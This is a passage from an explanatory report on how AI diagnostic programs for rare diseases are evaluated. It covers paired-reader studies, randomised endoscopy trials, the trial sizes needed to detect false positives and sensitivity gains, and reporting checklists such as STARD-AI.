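A paired-reader study compares decisions with and without the program on the same people, so differences between people largely cancel out. Suppose readers examine mammograms from 10,000 healthy women both ways and recall 400 without the program and 450 with it. If they had instead examined two separate groups of 10,000, the difference of 0.5 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.1 and could be due to chance.

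Suppose that in the paired study 350 women are recalled both with and without the program, 50 only without it and 100 only with it. The interval for the difference is then 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, so the program adds false positives. Only the 150 women whose two decisions conflict are informative about the difference.

These studies usually take place outside the clinic, with an enriched set of images, and readers may behave differently there. For this reason, Chalkidou and colleagues want the human comparison to come from clinical practice. In the editorial *Artificial intelligence for a rare disease*, Mori (2025) describes a related "low-prevalence effect" when doctors work with AI. Mori gives the example of a program with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity that suggests a rare stomach disease and recommends a biopsy. If 1 percent of patients had the disease, only 8 percent of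 these suggestions would be right, compared with 90 percent in a reading session where half the patients had it. A reader who learns to trust the program in the session may accept far too many of its suggestions in the clinic.

Endoscopists can do a paired study by examining each patient twice in a row. *AI Revolution in Upper GI* describes a trial with more than 1,800 patients, who had one examination with AI and one without, in either order. The team counted a tumour or precancerous growth as missed if only the second examination found it. The miss rate was 6.1 percent when the first examination used AI and 27.3 percent when it did not. For growths of 10 millimetres or less, the first examination missed 3 of 32 with AI and 11 of 26 without it.

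A paired study, in which each patient has both examinations, needs far fewer patients than a trial with separate groups, but it can't count growths that both examinations missed. To measure false positives, a team would also need to record which examination prompted each biopsy and how many biopsies were benign. A paired study works well when the question is whether the program changes doctors' decisions and a full trial would be too large.

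### Randomised trials

A randomised trial measures what happens to people when a service uses the program, including extra tests, findings and delays. It usually gives the false-positive rate of doctors and program together, as MASAI did. Running the program in the control group without showing doctors its results would also measure how often it flags healthy people on its own.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a Computer-Aided Device for Detecting Gastric Neoplasms*, randomly assigned 29,514 patients at 24 Chinese hospitals to stomach examinations with or without AI, and the result depended on who judged the biopsies.

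| | With AI | Without AI | Relative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasia, according to each hospital's pathologists | 4.06% | 3.57% | 1.14 (1.0 to 1.28) |
| Neoplasia, after expert review | 1.42% | 1.25% | 1.13 (0.92 to 1.38) |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 54% | 53% | not reported |

According to the hospitals' own pathologists, AI led to about 74 additional diagnoses among some 14,800 patients. After expert review, the difference fell to about 25, which was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit therefore came from diagnoses the experts did not confirm. Zhou (2026), in *AI-Assisted Endoscopy*, notes that the review reclassified 804 of 962 low-grade lesions as benign, but only 6 of 837 benign lesions as neoplasia.

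In screening, a biopsy can therefore fail to correct a false positive. The patient may be wrongly diagnosed with precancerous tissue, and a study that relies on the local pathology report will count the case as a correct detection. Randomisation does not prevent such errors, because the same pathologists judged both groups, but expert review of every suspicious biopsy revealed them.

Zhou reports that some endoscopists in the trial's control group switched the AI on, which could have hidden part of its effect. Some patients had symptoms and others came for screening, and more than half had a biopsy, so the trial's biopsy rates are a poor guide to the rates in people without symptoms.

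### Are large trials feasible for rare diseases?

Jaspers and colleagues describe evaluation in low-prevalence settings as a separate challenge, and cite *Large trials, rare events*, a 2026 article by Jong, de Groof and Bergman. The required trial size depends on the change the trial is meant to detect. The table is calculated for a prevalence of 0.5 percent, two equal groups, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level.

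| Change to detect | Rates compared | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate rises from 5 to 6 percent | 50 and 60 per 1,000 healthy people | about 16,000 |
| Sensitivity rises from 70 to 80 percent | 3.5 and 4.0 cases found per 1,000 people | about 470,000 |

A trial of ordinary size can therefore show whether a program increases false positives, but showing that it finds more cases may require a trial too large to run. The stomach trial would have needed about 143,000 patients, nearly five times as many as it had, to confirm an improvement from 1.25 to 1.42 percent.

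Breast screening trials can be very large because national programmes already invite millions of women. MASAI enrolled about 106,000, and Chalkidou and colleagues cite a British trial of a different imaging technique that needs 100,000 women to detect a difference of one interval cancer per 1,000. Trials for Barrett's oesophagus are much smaller. The American College of Gastroenterology (ACG, 2025) reviewed a trial of 3,453 patients that compared endoscopy every two years with endoscopy only when symptoms called for it. The trial found no difference in survival, but ACG considers it probably too small to detect one. It did not involve AI, which would presumably have an even smaller additional effect on survival.

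Observational studies can be larger, but they are harder to interpret. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence‐Assisted Endoscopy on Screening for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer* analysed 49,980 people at a Japanese health-screening facility. Such facilities in Japan find stomach cancer in 0.30 to 0.87 percent of those examined. With AI, endoscopists found more stomach cancers and took more biopsies, and a larger share of the biopsies showed cancer. This higher PPV doesn't necessarily mean fewer false positives. If biopsies rise from 1,000 to 1,200 and their PPV from 5 to 6 percent, benign biopsies still increase from 950 to 1,128.

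Experts disagree about whether the existing evidence is enough. In *Screening strategies for the early detection of non-cardia gastric cancer*, about 66 percent of an Asia-Pacific panel voted in 2026 in favour of AI-assisted endoscopy for regions where stomach cancer is fairly uncommon. This was too few for a consensus, and the panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low. *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett’s Esophagus* mentions a prospective study at four British hospital trusts that has not yet reported results.

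For a rare disease, a sensible compromise is to measure false positives in a consecutive cohort and sensitivity in a larger collection of early cases, then use a paired study to see how doctors respond. These studies can't show whether screening with the program saves lives, but a service can measure the false-positive rate in a few weeks instead of waiting for a trial that can never recruit enough patients.

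### What guidance asks for, and what studies report

The UK principles cover most of the problems described here. Chalkidou and colleagues ask for a threshold chosen in advance, the full two-by-two table, confidence intervals, and predictive values calculated at the prevalence found in UK screening. They also ask for a formal sample-size calculation and results for important subtypes of disease and groups of participants. Their claim that AUROC overestimates performance when the disease is rare is debatable, because simulations by Richardson and colleagues contradict it.

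General reporting checklists also cover details that readers need to judge whether a false-positive rate will carry over to healthy people. STARD, the checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers whether participants formed a consecutive series, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and which other conditions the remaining participants had. STARD-AI (2025) extends that checklist to AI. Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), which applies to prediction models, teams that rebalanced their training data should explain why and describe any later recalibration.

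Reporting checklists such as STARD-AI make a study's weaknesses visible but don't prevent them. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge the risk of bias in accuracy studies, including whether the investigators avoided a case-control design and whether every participant had the same reference standard. A study can report everything STARD-AI requires and still be rated at high risk of bias.

Regulators allow enriched studies, as in the FDA guidance described earlier. A program can therefore reach the market before anyone has measured its false-positive rate in a screening population, and a local silent trial may be the first study to measure it.

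Published studies often fall well short of the guidance. Chalkidou and colleagues cite earlier reviews of AI in medical imaging in which only 2 of 171 papers gave a sample-size estimate. Eight of the 11 studies in a review on diabetic retinopathy used one of two public image collections as a test set. In one of these collections, only 4 percent of the images were of insufficient quality, which may be better than a screening service can expect. External testing is also still rare for Barrett's oesophagus. According to *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett’s Esophagus*, most published accuracy figures come from images held back at the same institution, or occasionally the same country, that supplied the training data.
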